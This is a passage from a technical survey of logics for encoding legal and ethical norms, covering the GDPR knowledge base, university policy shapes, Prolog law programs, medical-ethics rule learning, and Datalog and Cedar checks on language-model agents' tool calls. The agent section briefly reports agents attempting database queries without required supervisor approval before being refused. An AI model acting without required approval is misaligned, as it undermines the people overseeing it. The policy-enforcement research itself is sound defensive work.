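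| Dynamic | Forbidding the act would make the norms contradict each other in some possible situation | Complete for the second level of the hierarchy |

Suppose people with a salary must pay tax, and people over 18 may vote. These rules give someone with a salary no static permission to vote, because having a salary does not show that someone is over 18. They do give a dynamic permission, because a new rule banning salaried people from voting would contradict the existing permission for a salaried 30-year-old. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) extends this account of permission to the rest of the input/output family.

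All of this is propositional. Sun and Robaldo expected that adding first-order logic would make reasoning intractable, and they planned to look for manageable fragments.

### The GDPR in 966 formulas

Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini (2020), in *The DAPRECO knowledge base*, needed first-order logic because the GDPR is about every company and every person whose data a company handles. Their knowledge base contains 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules ("X counts as Y"). Robaldo wrote them in about four months with a purpose-built editor.

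The formulas are still pairs, but each half is now a list of first-order statements joined by "and". To keep the lists flat, with no formula inside another, DAPRECO relies on reification, which means treating an event or state as an object. The standard example is "John wishes to be blond":

wish′(w, John, b) ∧ blond′(b, John) ∧ RexistAtTime(w, t)

Here b is the state of John being blond, and w is his wish for that state. The last part means that the wish really exists at time t. The formula has no such part for b, so it leaves open whether John is blond. It treats w and b as objects, like John himself, whereas a modal logic would need a "wishes" operator with a formula inside it.

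Obligations can become objects in the same way. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a company that has published personal data and is obliged to erase them must also take reasonable steps to inform other companies that are processing them. The condition of this duty is itself a duty, which plain input/output logic cannot express. DAPRECO therefore represents each norm twice, once as a pair that produces the obligation and once as a constitutive rule that records as a fact that the company is obliged. If each of the 347 obligations and permissions has such a rule, these make up more than half of the constitutive rules.

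Exceptions are also written as ordinary statements. For example, consent makes processing lawful, but a child under 16 cannot give valid consent alone. The rule about consent includes the condition "no exception can be derived", and a second rule derives an exception when a child under 16 consents alone. Robaldo and colleagues argue that legislation needs nothing more elaborate, because legislators sometimes write exceptions into the law and courts or later amendments supply the rest, so a program does not have to infer which rule overrides which.

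Someone still has to maintain these conditions by hand. EU countries may lower the age limit to as little as 13, so another rule sets the limit at 16 unless there is an exception. As an illustration, the paper adds a rule that sets it at 14 for France, but it prints no rule that marks French cases as exceptions, so a program using the printed rules would derive both 16 and 14 for a French case.

### What flat formulas hide

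A prover has built-in rules for ∧, ∨ and ¬. Reified "or" and "not" are only names of relations, like "owns", so their logical meaning has to come from extra axioms. Robaldo and colleagues give two such axioms. If an "or" state exists, at least one of its alternatives exists, and if a "not" state exists, the state it negates does not.

Both axioms work in one direction only. In the paper's example, anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. This rule applies when the "or" state exists. If John is blond, his blondness exists, but neither axiom lets the prover infer that the "or" state exists, so it cannot conclude that John must leave. Adding the converse axiom would fix this. Each reified notion needs its own axioms. For example, "the robot knows that p" would not imply p without one.

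Vague terms in a legal text stay vague when it is translated into logic. The GDPR requires a company that processes data for another to report breaches to it "without undue delay". In DAPRECO, the report must come no earlier than the discovery of the breach and must have the property "nonDelayed". Nothing connects this property to the number of hours that have passed, so a program cannot distinguish a report after one hour from a report after a year unless someone specifies which counts as "nonDelayed". The vagueness is partly deliberate, since legislators leave such words for the courts to interpret. DAPRECO can store rival interpretations. In an invented example, one court treats every unauthorised access as a data breach, another requires more than unauthorised access, and a third makes an exception for security tests.

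Reasoning with flat formulas can also require a lot of computation. In one of the paper's examples, which is not from the GDPR, a secretary must write down every obligation of her manager. Suppose two managers act as each other's secretary, and one of them has to dress elegantly for a party. The other must write that down. The first must then write down the obligation to write it down, and so on without end. Listing both people by name does not prevent this, because obligations are now objects and each step creates a new one. In 1981 Catriel Beeri and Moshe Vardi proved that, in general, no algorithm can decide what follows from rules that introduce new objects.

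DAPRECO's vocabulary comes from an ontology, a structured list of concepts such as "controller" and "personal data". The ontology is written in a description logic, a decidable fragment of first-order logic for defining classes and the relations between them. Robaldo and colleagues say the ontology therefore adds no complexity. That may be true, but its decidability does not extend to the rules built on it.

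A program can avoid the problem by answering an easier question, whether a given set of data satisfies the rules. In a thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Frank developed a converter from DAPRECO's formulas to SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, so that regulators could check a company's declared practices automatically. SHACL is a web standard for checking data stored as a graph, in which labelled links connect items such as students and courses. A SHACL "shape" states which links a kind of item must or must not have. A validator does model checking on one finite model, the graph, and reports every item that breaks a shape.

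### 443 university rules

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, generate SHACL shapes directly from English. Their source is five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand, with 81 pages and 1,663 sentences. The program works in three main steps:

1. A small language model, Mistral 7B, labels each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or none of these. This yields 443 rules.
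2. The model translates each rule into first-order logic with one deontic operator, such as ∀x (Student(x) → O(payFee(x))).
3. Fixed templates turn the formula into a shape. An obligation requires at least one link of the relevant kind, and a prohibition allows none.

The second step succeeded for 351 rules. For the other 92, the model wrote the shape directly from the English sentence. Most of these are long or compound, such as one that lets students join a waiting list and also prescribes how staff must serve them. Forty-two of the resulting shapes have syntax errors, and the project's demonstration software skips them.

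Kaewsawee and colleagues then checked whether any of the 443 rules needs higher-order logic, and found none that does. A program searched the sentences and formulas for six signs of it, including quantification over predicates and rules about other rules. Kaewsawee also read the 92 sentences that had no formula and judged that first-order logic could express all of them. From zero cases in 443, they calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.67%.

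They call this an audit finding and not a proof, and it is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The search of the formulas was unlikely to find anything, because the program had asked the model for first-order formulas. The search of the sentences could find only wording that someone had anticipated, and one person read about a fifth of the rules. The 0.67% accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but these are all the rules the program found in five documents from one university. The main uncertainties are whether the search missed something and whether a hospital's rules would be similar.

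Whether a rule needs more than first-order logic also depends on what "needs" means. Six rules looked at first like rules about rules, including one that lets the Registrar waive a course prerequisite in cases of documented hardship. Kaewsawee and colleagues count them as first-order because a predicate can stand for the waiver. Similarly, reification makes even "no rule the hospital adopts may allow disclosure without consent" first-order by treating rules as objects and "allows" as a relation between a rule and an act. The prover then has no information about what any particular rule allows until someone lists it. A finding of zero is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the first-order versions keep everything that matters.

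Some of the formulas clearly don't capture the full rule. One rule says that all students must pay tuition fees before each semester, but its printed formula, the payFee example above, leaves out the semester requirement. The paper may have simplified its formulas for display, but the shape beside this one has the same gap. It requires at least one payment link, so a student who paid once, years ago, passes the check.

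Even if first-order logic can express the rules, reasoning about them may be undecidable. The validator only checks existing data. Determining whether any student could comply with all the rules at once is harder, because Paolo Pareti and colleagues proved in 2020 that satisfiability is undecidable for full SHACL. The rules themselves may need much less than full SHACL. Apart from the deontic operator, the formulas in the paper's examples have only one variable each, and first-order logic with one variable is decidable. It would be more useful for a robot designer to know how many of the 443 rules fit into a decidable fragment than to know that none needs higher-order logic.

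The program stores 12 exceptions as annotations that mark one rule as overriding another. A SHACL validator ignores these annotations, so it still reports a violation for a student who has a valid waiver. Defeasible deontic logic records the same kind of override in its superiority relation, which the prover uses to withdraw conclusions. Kaewsawee and colleagues leave a defeasible layer to future work.

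### What is left of a permission

Translation distorts permissions the most. One of the university's rules says that students may live off campus from their second semester. The model first has to recognise this as a permission, which it did for 49 of the 75 permissions. It mistook 22 for obligations. If this rule had been one of the 22, the validator would have reported every student who lives on campus. A newer or larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but wording also matters. Mistral recognised almost none of the permissions in a set of lease contracts, which grant them with phrases like "shall be entitled to".

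The printed formula is ∀x (Student(x) → P(offCampus(x))), which omits the second semester. The template then produces a shape about off-campus residence with the severity level "Info" and no minimum or maximum number of links. Any data satisfy this shape, so it never changes the validator's report. The permission remains only as a label and a copy of the English sentence for people to read.

For the disclosure norm, this would give the wrong result. Part (a) would become a shape that allows no disclosures, and part (b) an Info shape with no effect. If the robot disclosed Ana's record with her consent, the validator would report a violation. In defeasible deontic logic, the permission in part (b) is a defeater that blocks the ban.

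SHACL can do better if the designer models the data differently. Each disclosure can be its own object, as in DAPRECO, with links to the record, the recipient and any consent form. A shape can then require every disclosure to have a consent form. This gives the right result for both parts, but only because the designer has merged them into a single obligation. If the hospital later allows disclosure under a court order, someone has to rewrite that obligation, because adding a new permission to the graph would have no effect.

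## Horn clauses in law and medical ethics

The GDPR project needed hundreds of first-order formulas that treat events and duties as objects. In the summer of 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri had translated most of the British Nationality Act into a much smaller language, Horn clauses extended to allow negated conditions. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. About twenty years later, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson used rules of the same form for dilemmas in medical ethics. Horn clauses are fast to evaluate, but they can't express a simple choice such as "notify the physician or the family".

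### From facts to a least model

The linear-time method for Horn clauses, which counts each rule's missing conditions, is called forward chaining. Suppose a care robot has four rules:

- r₁: collapse → emergency
- r₂: emergency ∧ unconscious → call-team
- r₃: call-team → log-call
- r₄: emergency ∧ guardian-present → tell-guardian

Ana has collapsed and is unconscious. The program processes one fact at a time:

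| Fact processed | Conditions missing in r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 2, 1, 2 | |
| collapse | 0, 2, 1, 2 | emergency |
| unconscious | 0, 1, 1, 2 | |
| emergency | 0, 0, 1, 1 | call-team |
| call-team | 0, 0, 0, 1 | log-call |
| log-call | 0, 0, 0, 1 | |

These rules have six conditions in total, so the program lowers a count at most six times, whatever the facts are. An index from each fact to the rules that have it as a condition lets the program find those rules without searching, which keeps the total time linear.

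The five facts in the first column form the least model. They are the only facts that are true in every situation that satisfies the rules and the starting facts, so the program only has to look up an atom in this list to find out whether it follows.

### The intersection test

We can represent a situation by the set of atoms that are true in it. If a Horn theory allows two situations, it also allows their intersection, where only the atoms they share are true. Suppose the theory includes the rule a ∧ b → c. If the intersection contains a and b, then both original situations contain them, so both also contain c, and so does the intersection. The intersection also obeys any ban on a and b together, because it could contain both atoms only if the original situations did.

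The converse is true as well. Suppose the situations that a propositional theory allows are closed under intersection, meaning that the intersection of any two is also allowed. Collect every Horn clause that the theory implies, and let m be any situation that obeys all of them. The proof that the theory allows m takes three steps:

1. Some allowed situation contains m. Otherwise the theory would imply a ban on having all of m's atoms true together, and m would break that ban.
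2. Intersect all the allowed situations that contain m. The result is allowed, by the closure assumption.
3. If an atom a is in this intersection, the theory implies the Horn clause "if all of m's atoms are true, so is a". Since m obeys that clause, it already contains a. The intersection is therefore m itself.

So a propositional theory has a Horn equivalent exactly when its set of models is closed under intersection.

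Let p stand for "the robot notifies the physician" and f for "the robot notifies the family". The norm p ∨ f allows three situations: {p}, {f} and {p, f}. The intersection of {p} and {f} is the empty set, in which the robot notifies nobody. The models of a Horn theory are closed under intersection, so any Horn theory that allows {p} and {f} must also allow the empty set. Since the norm forbids the empty set, no Horn theory in these atoms expresses it.

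Whether the norm is a Horn clause depends on the choice of atoms. With the atoms "the physician is uninformed" and "the family is uninformed", it becomes a ban on both being true, which is a Horn clause. But replacing atoms with their opposites doesn't always work. Suppose the robot must notify exactly one of the physician, Ana's sister and her guardian. The requirement to notify at least one of them becomes a Horn clause only if the designer replaces two or more of the three atoms. For any two people whose atoms are replaced, the ban on notifying both then becomes a requirement that at least one be uninformed, which isn't a Horn clause.

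### The nearest Horn theories

Kautz and Selman (1996), in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, keep the speed of Horn clauses by approximating the original theory with two Horn theories, one weaker and one stronger. The best weaker theory is the strongest Horn theory that the original implies. A best stronger theory is a Horn theory that implies the original and is no stronger than necessary.

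For p ∨ f, the best weaker theory is empty. It must allow {p}, {f} and {p, f}, and therefore also the intersection of the first two, so it allows all four possible situations. The two best stronger theories each keep only one of the clause's positive atoms, so one requires the robot to notify the physician and the other requires it to notify the family.

If the hospital checked its logs against the weaker theory, it would never catch a robot that told nobody. Checking them against the stronger theory p would catch that robot, but would also flag one that had rightly told the family.

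Kautz and Selman use the two theories to answer queries quickly. If the weaker theory implies the query, the answer is yes, and if the stronger theory doesn't imply it, the answer is no. In the remaining cases the program can return "don't know" or run a slower prover on the original theory. Schachte, Søndergaard and colleagues (2010) point out that a negative answer from the weaker theory alone doesn't settle the query.

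Suppose the query is whether the robot must notify the physician. If the program uses f as its stronger theory, it correctly answers no, but if it uses p, it can't answer. In either case, it can't confirm that the robot must notify one of the two, even though that is the norm.

Computing the best approximations is computationally hard. A best approximation is consistent exactly when the original theory is, and checking a Horn theory for consistency takes linear time. A fast way to compute best approximations of reasonable length would therefore give a fast check of the original theory's consistency, which is an NP-complete problem. Kautz and Selman's procedure for the stronger theory tries the different ways of keeping one positive atom per clause, and 20 norms with two options each give about a million combinations.

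The program does this work once, before any queries arrive, and still has a usable approximation if interrupted. Kautz and Selman also suggest that when reasoning would take too long, a robot could try to find the answer with its sensors. This helps with questions of fact, such as whether the physician is in the building, but not with questions about what a norm requires.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

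The 1981 Act determines who is a British citizen. Sadri translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months, without help from a lawyer. The complete program has about 500 rules, of which roughly 150 ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory by the end of 1983.

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or is settled there. In simplified notation, with ← for "if", this becomes:

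- Acquires(x, y, 1.1) ← BornInUK(x) ∧ BornOn(x, y) ∧ AfterStart(y) ∧ QualifyingParent(x, y)
- QualifyingParent(x, y) ← Parent(z, x) ∧ Citizen(z, y)
- QualifyingParent(x, y) ← Parent(z, x) ∧ Settled(z, y)

The "or" causes no difficulty because it is in the conditions, where it adds a second rule. Sergot and colleagues correctly expected that the Act would never need an "or" in a conclusion, since legislation is meant to be definite.

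The program runs in Prolog, a programming language that applies rules backwards, from a conclusion to the conditions that would prove it. To find out whether a boy called Peter is a citizen, the program prompts the user for when and where he was born and who his father is. The user can ask why the program needs a fact or how it reached a conclusion, and the program shows the relevant rule. Backward search can loop forever, so Prolog sometimes fails to prove a conclusion that follows from the rules.

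Many provisions have exceptions, which the program handles with negation as failure. It treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q fails. This is reasonable if the rules list every way Q could be true. Sergot and colleagues warn that it would be wrong if, for example, other legislation offered another route to citizenship.

Section 1(2) was harder to formalize. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either qualifies, so by negation as failure it concludes that neither does. It then treats the contrary as shown and does not grant the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended.

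The 'contrary is shown' condition requires evidence that something is not the case, but no rule in this language can have a negative conclusion. Sergot and colleagues therefore defined "not born to a qualifying parent" as a positive predicate that holds only if both parents are known and neither qualifies. Fully defining "was not a citizen" would have required rules for how every route to citizenship can fail, so the program asks the user instead.

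Another clause covers a person who became a citizen by descent "or would have done so but for his having died". The program can derive what is true given the facts, but not what would be true if one fact were different. Sergot and colleagues wrote a second set of rules for people who had died before the Act took effect but otherwise met the conditions. They call this "extremely tedious", and it loses the convenience that led the drafters to use the phrase. They also considered having Prolog temporarily delete the fact of the death, but then the rules would no longer have a purely logical meaning.

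Vague terms remain in the program as assumptions, so its answers can be conditional, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character." The untranslated parts of the Act are mostly amendments to other laws, offences, and decisions left to a minister's discretion.

### Definitions and duties

The program made Prolog influential in British work on law and computing, and *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* reports that many saw Prolog as the de facto standard. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Introducing the Logic and Law Corner*, wrote in 2007 that the program's success was "not readily transferable" to other areas of law. The Act was new, so it raised few questions of interpretation, whereas many laws contain general norms that conflict and abstract terms that courts have to interpret. They also note that many legal sentences contain "may", "must" or "shall", which is why researchers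 turned to deontic logic.

Sergot and colleagues had said much the same about their choice. They describe the Act as largely definitional and say they picked it partly because it was self-contained and had no case law yet. Rules of the form "X if Y" can determine who counts as a citizen, which is a different kind of question from what an official must do and what follows if she doesn't do it.

The Act does contain some prohibitions, and *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (Kowalski, 1989) proposes treating them as integrity constraints, a database term for conditions that the data must always satisfy. Section 40(5) forbids the minister to deprive anyone of citizenship unless he is satisfied that the person's remaining a citizen isn't conducive to the public good. If this were written as an ordinary rule, "if the minister deprives someone of citizenship,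 he is satisfied", a program would infer from any deprivation, however arbitrary, that the minister was satisfied of this. If it is written as a constraint, the minister violates it when he deprives someone of citizenship without being satisfied.

Constraints like this one can often be compiled into ordinary rules. Here, the program adds "the minister is satisfied" to the conditions of each rule that allows deprivation. This doesn't work for every provision. One subsection frees the minister from having to give reasons for certain decisions, but its concepts occur nowhere else in the Act, so there is no rule to add a condition to. Kowalski therefore concludes that the language needs explicit constraints. He leaves the question of whether positive duties could also be constraints for further research.

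Duties that people can break are awkward to write as constraints, because a constraint must always hold. The rule-writer has to include the consequence, as in "the borrower returns the book on time or owes a fine". Either outcome satisfies this constraint, so the rule-writer has to record separately that returning the book is better.

*Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) describes a restricted form of English that translates into Prolog. In this language, "must" and "it is permitted that" are predicates that can take a whole sentence as an argument. In one example, a borrower has to pay $550 in June 2015 and $525 a year later. If she misses a payment and the lender notifies her, she has two days to pay and to give notice that she has paid. In the paper's test, she makes the second payment but gives notice a day late, which puts her in default. The rules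 can therefore represent an obligation, its violation and the chance to remedy it.

However, "must" has no logical properties of its own in this language. A program could derive both that the borrower must pay and that she must not pay without detecting a conflict, unless someone wrote a rule to detect it. "Permitted" can also refer to a legal power, the ability to bring about a legal change, rather than a permission. Kowalski and colleagues point out that a party to a financial contract has such a power when it may set a date for early termination, since the contract ends on that date if the party sets one.

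### Medical duties as integers

The Andersons built their first medical program, MedEthEx, with Chris Armen around 2005. It deals with one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of biomedical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Each action gets an integer for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

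In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because of long-standing religious beliefs:

| Action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |

The ethicists' answer is to accept the patient's refusal. If he refuses because of an irrational fear of medicine, however, his decision is less autonomous. Accepting it then scores only +1 for autonomy, and the right answer is to try again to change his mind.

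The program learns a principle that compares two actions by subtracting the second action's integers from the first's. Written as clauses, the principle prefers the first action if any of these conditions holds:

1. Autonomy is at least 3.
2. Avoiding harm is at least 1, and autonomy is at least −2.
3. Doing good is at least 3, and autonomy is at least −2.
4. Avoiding harm is at least −1, doing good is at least −3, and autonomy is at least −1.

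In the religious case, accepting beats trying again by 3 on autonomy, so it satisfies clause 1. In the fearful case, accepting leads by only 2, and trying again wins under clause 2 because it leads by 4 on avoiding harm. In plain English, the worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause harm or forgo a great benefit.

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that fit given examples. Each training case supplies a positive example, and the same case with its actions swapped supplies a negative one. The program starts with a clause permissive enough to cover every example, then raises the clause's minimum values until it covers no negative examples. It then adds clauses for any positive examples still uncovered. The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of values, and the principle learned from four of them gave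 the answer ethicists agreed on for the other 14.

That is an efficient use of four examples, but there were only 18 cases, and people had already done the difficult part by turning each patient's situation into integers. The Andersons' later program, GenEth (2014), needs less preparation because it works out the relevant duties and their ranges in a dialogue with an ethicist. To test its principles in four domains, the Andersons gave 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances (88%). One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 instances (85%). Some of the questions came from the training cases, so the figure for new cases alone could be lower.

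These programs treat two situations with the same integers as identical. In the double-effect example, Ana gets the same help and loses the same privacy whether Ben overhears the loudspeaker or the robot tells him directly. Both actions would therefore probably get the same integers, and the principle could not be used to distinguish a side effect from a means. The integers also don't represent who suffers a harm, or whether the robot is making up for an earlier violation.

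Comparing actions in pairs does handle "the physician or the family" well. If the two notifications have the same integers, every difference is zero, so clause 4 holds in both directions and the robot can choose either.

With three options, though, the principle can go round in a circle. Suppose they all score 0 for doing good, and their other values are:

| Action | Avoiding harm | Respecting autonomy |
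|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | +2 |

A is preferred to B and B to C under clause 2, but C is preferred to A under clause 1, and none of these preferences holds in reverse, so they form a cycle. This problem does not arise in MedEthEx because its dilemma has only two options. A robot that ranked all its possible actions this way would need a way to break such cycles.

### Choices and exceptions in answer set programming

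Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia published an encoding of trolley cases and the doctrine of double effect in answer set programming in 2015. This language adds negation as failure to Horn clauses, but it allows a program to have several models, called stable models or answer sets. The norm about the physician and the family can become two rules:

- p ← not f
- f ← not p

To test whether a set of atoms is a stable model, a solver deletes every rule that the set blocks, then deletes the "not" conditions from the rules that remain. These rules form a Horn theory, and the set is stable if it equals that theory's least model. For {p}, the solver deletes the second rule because its condition is "not p". The first rule becomes the fact p, so the least model is {p} and the set passes. {f} passes in the same way. For the empty set, both rules stay and the least model is {p,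 f}, so the empty set fails.

The set {p, f} isn't a stable model either, because it blocks both rules, although the norm allows the robot to notify both parties. The designer can fix this by letting the solver choose whether each atom is true and adding a constraint that requires the robot to notify at least one party. The program then has exactly the three stable models that the norm allows. Since stable models don't have to be closed under intersection, the limit on Horn clauses no longer applies.

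The language also has a second, "strong" negation, which means that something is definitely false. The rule for the abandoned baby needs both kinds. She counts as born to a qualifying parent if it can't be shown (negation as failure) that she was not (strong negation).

In 2017 Berreby and colleagues turned their approach into a general framework with separate groups of rules for what actions do, what causes what, which outcomes are good, and which actions are right. A user can replace one ethical principle with another and keep the rest of the rules, much as LogiKEy lets its users replace the logic.

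These gains require giving up the linear running time. Deciding whether a propositional program has a stable model is NP-complete, and allowing "or" in conclusions raises the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995. Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions in linear time, but only because it does not allow this kind of choice between alternatives. Most solvers also ground the rules first, which can make the program very large.

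In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) use a system that works with variables directly. They note that this version of the language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, so a query may run forever, as in first-order logic.

They write "p is obligatory" as a constraint that rejects every model without p. "It ought to be that if q then p" and "if q, then p is obligatory" both become the same constraint, which rejects models where q is true and p is not. Standard deontic logic distinguishes these two statements, and part of the trouble with Chisholm's paradox was deciding which to use.

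Because a constraint can't be broken, Gupta and colleagues attach a condition that switches the constraint off. If the condition is Ana's consent, parts (a) and (b) of the disclosure norm work as intended. But a leak without consent leaves the program with no stable model, so it can't derive the duty to tell Ana. If the designer makes the leak a condition that also switches off the ban, the duty to tell her can take effect. However, the ban then counts as lifted, and the program has no record that the robot did anything wrong unless someone adds a separate atom for violations.

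## Permission rules for language-model agents in Datalog and Cedar

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out by calling tools. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed checking each tool call against written rules before it runs. The check must always finish, so they chose rule languages with limited expressive power. Two of these are Datalog, a restricted form of the Horn-clause programs in the previous section, and Cedar, a language for permissions.

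### Datalog

Datalog dates from the 1970s. Its rules resemble those of the British Nationality Act program, with two restrictions. The rules can't contain function symbols, which build names for further individuals, as in "the guardian of x". Every variable in a rule's conclusion must also occur in its conditions. A derived fact can therefore refer only to individuals already named in the data or the rules.

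This is why evaluation always terminates. With 1,000 individuals, a two-place relation can hold for at most a million pairs, so forward chaining eventually runs out of new facts. With a function symbol, it could keep deriving facts about the guardian's guardian and so on without end, much as in the DAPRECO example of the two secretaries.

Datalog also has polynomial data complexity, meaning that for a fixed set of rules, its running time is polynomial in the number of facts. As with grounding, a rule with k variables has at most nᵏ copies over n individuals, and adding patients doesn't change k. If the rules are also part of the input, k can grow, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Data complexity is the more useful measure for a hospital that rarely changes its rules but updates its records every minute.

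Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog to decide which actions an agent may take. Their program keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and links two events if the earlier one may have influenced the later one. Rules in their style can cover parts (a) and (b) of the disclosure norm:

- Carries(e, r) ← Reads(e, r)
- Carries(e, r) ← DependsOn(e, e′) ∧ Carries(e′, r)
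- Deny(e) ← Sends(e, z) ∧ Carries(e, r) ∧ RecordOf(r, x) ∧ z ≠ x ∧ not Consents(x, r, z)

Suppose the robot reads Ana's record, writes a summary and emails it to Ben. The second rule refers to itself, so the program can trace the email back to the record through any number of steps. First-order logic can't define "depends on, through any number of steps" from single steps, so Datalog is more expressive in this respect.

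The links are conservative because they treat each message from the language model as depending on everything in the history the model received. An email to Ben about visiting hours therefore counts as carrying Ana's record if the robot read the record earlier in the same conversation. The rules can't distinguish an email that reveals the record from one that the robot merely wrote after reading it.

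The "not" in the last rule is stratified negation. The program works in layers and applies "not Consents" only after it has derived every fact about consent. Stratification excludes pairs of rules like "p if not f" and "f if not p", which gave answer set programs several models, so every Datalog policy has exactly one result. If that result includes Deny for an action, the program blocks the action, even if the result also includes Allow. If it includes neither, the designer's default applies.

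Palumbo and colleagues give three reasons for choosing Datalog: it can follow chains of influence or approval, it always returns an answer quickly, and designers can check policies for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment. The evidence for speed is good. With 32 agents running at once in a simulated airline's customer service, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Across the airline and a simulated shop, average task time rose by less than 7% and average cost by less than 4%.

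The delays are longer when an agent has to recover from a refusal. In a system for assessing drug safety, agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a database. They often tried without it, were refused, asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. In a small test with classified files, the average rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1, depending on the policy.

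The checks didn't generally stop agents from completing their tasks. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, though one of the three language models did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues qualify the third reason themselves, noting that the analyses are not always complete for recursive policies. Oded Shmueli proved in 1987 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recursive Datalog programs, whether the two always give the same answers. A hospital that rewrites its policy may therefore be unable to confirm that the new version permits exactly what the old one did.

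### Cedar

Cedar omits recursion and can answer that question. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed the language, and *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a design balanced to allow a sound and complete translation into logic. A Cedar policy is a set of rules that each begin with "permit" or "forbid". A rule names a principal (who acts), an action and a resource (what they act on), and can add conditions with "when" and "unless". The conditions can refer to attributes of these three and to the context, which holds further details of the request.

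Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. A request that matches no rule is denied, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. In symbols, if P₁ to Pₘ are the conditions of the permit rules and F₁ to Fₙ those of the forbid rules, a request is allowed exactly when

(P₁ ∨ ... ∨ Pₘ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ ... ∨ Fₙ)

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so each condition can be translated into a formula of fixed size. To compare an old policy with a new one, a program uses an SMT solver, which handles numbers, text and sets as well as propositional logic, to search for a request that satisfies one policy's formula but not the other's. The solver either returns such a request or proves that none exists. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the translation from policies to formulas is sound, complete and decidable.

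Analysis can still be slow in the worst case. Conditions can combine any number of yes-or-no attributes, so finding a request that a policy allows is at least as hard as propositional satisfiability. Checking whether a policy allows a given request is much easier because it is a form of model checking.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of mistakes that the analysis can find. In one, a permit rule allows gold customers refunds below $100, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together the rules block every gold refund, though each looks reasonable alone. In another, an editor adds a condition to an "unless" clause. The condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product goes from denied to allowed, even though the edit looks stricter.

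### The disclosure norm as a Cedar policy

The example of the gold refunds shows how not to write the disclosure norm. If part (a) were a forbid rule and part (b) a separate permit rule, the ban would win and Ana's consent would have no effect. One rule can instead cover both parts:

```
permit (
  principal == Robot::"ward",
  action == Action::"disclose",
  resource is Record
)
when {
  context.recipient == resource.patient ||
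  resource.consentedRecipients.contains(context.recipient)
};
```

The ban in part (a) follows from denial by default. The first condition lets the robot show patients their own records, which part (a) never prohibited. The rule applies without grounding to every patient and visitor, including those who arrive later, because each request specifies the individuals involved.

This version is open to later additions. If someone adds a rule that permits the robot to send files to relatives, that rule also permits disclosures without consent. The hospital can prevent this with an explicit ban:

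```
forbid (
  principal == Robot::"ward",
  action == Action::"disclose",
  resource is Record
)
when { context.recipient != resource.patient }
unless {
  resource.consentedRecipients.contains(context.recipient)
};
```

No other rule can now override the ban, so an exception for court orders has to go into its "unless" clause. Sealed records need only a new rule that forbids disclosing them, which automatically overrides consent. Defeasible deontic logic lets the author rank any two conflicting rules, whereas Cedar always ranks forbid over permit.

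Cedar has no weak permission, since it denies any act that no rule mentions. A denial doesn't show whether the hospital banned the act or never considered it. *How We Built Cedar* explains that Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation fails, so errors can change the verdict. If a record has no list of approved recipients, Cedar ignores a ban that tries to read the list, although the disclosure still needs a matching permit rule.

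Real permissions depend on comparing one individual with another's attributes, as these rules do. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested a simpler rule language that can compare a field only with a constant, as in "role equals nurse". He judged that it could express 8 of the 35 conditions (23%) in Cedar's published examples, and that 24 of the other 27 were ruled out because they compare individuals. With only constants, the disclosure rule would need a separate copy for each patient and approved recipient.

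The same language did better on 49 policies for managing computer clusters, covering 28 of them after Chernov let rules range over the items in a list, up from 3. The 23% figure for Cedar measures the limits of his language rather than Cedar's, and it is approximate because he alone classified the Cedar conditions, by reading them.

### Duties without a request

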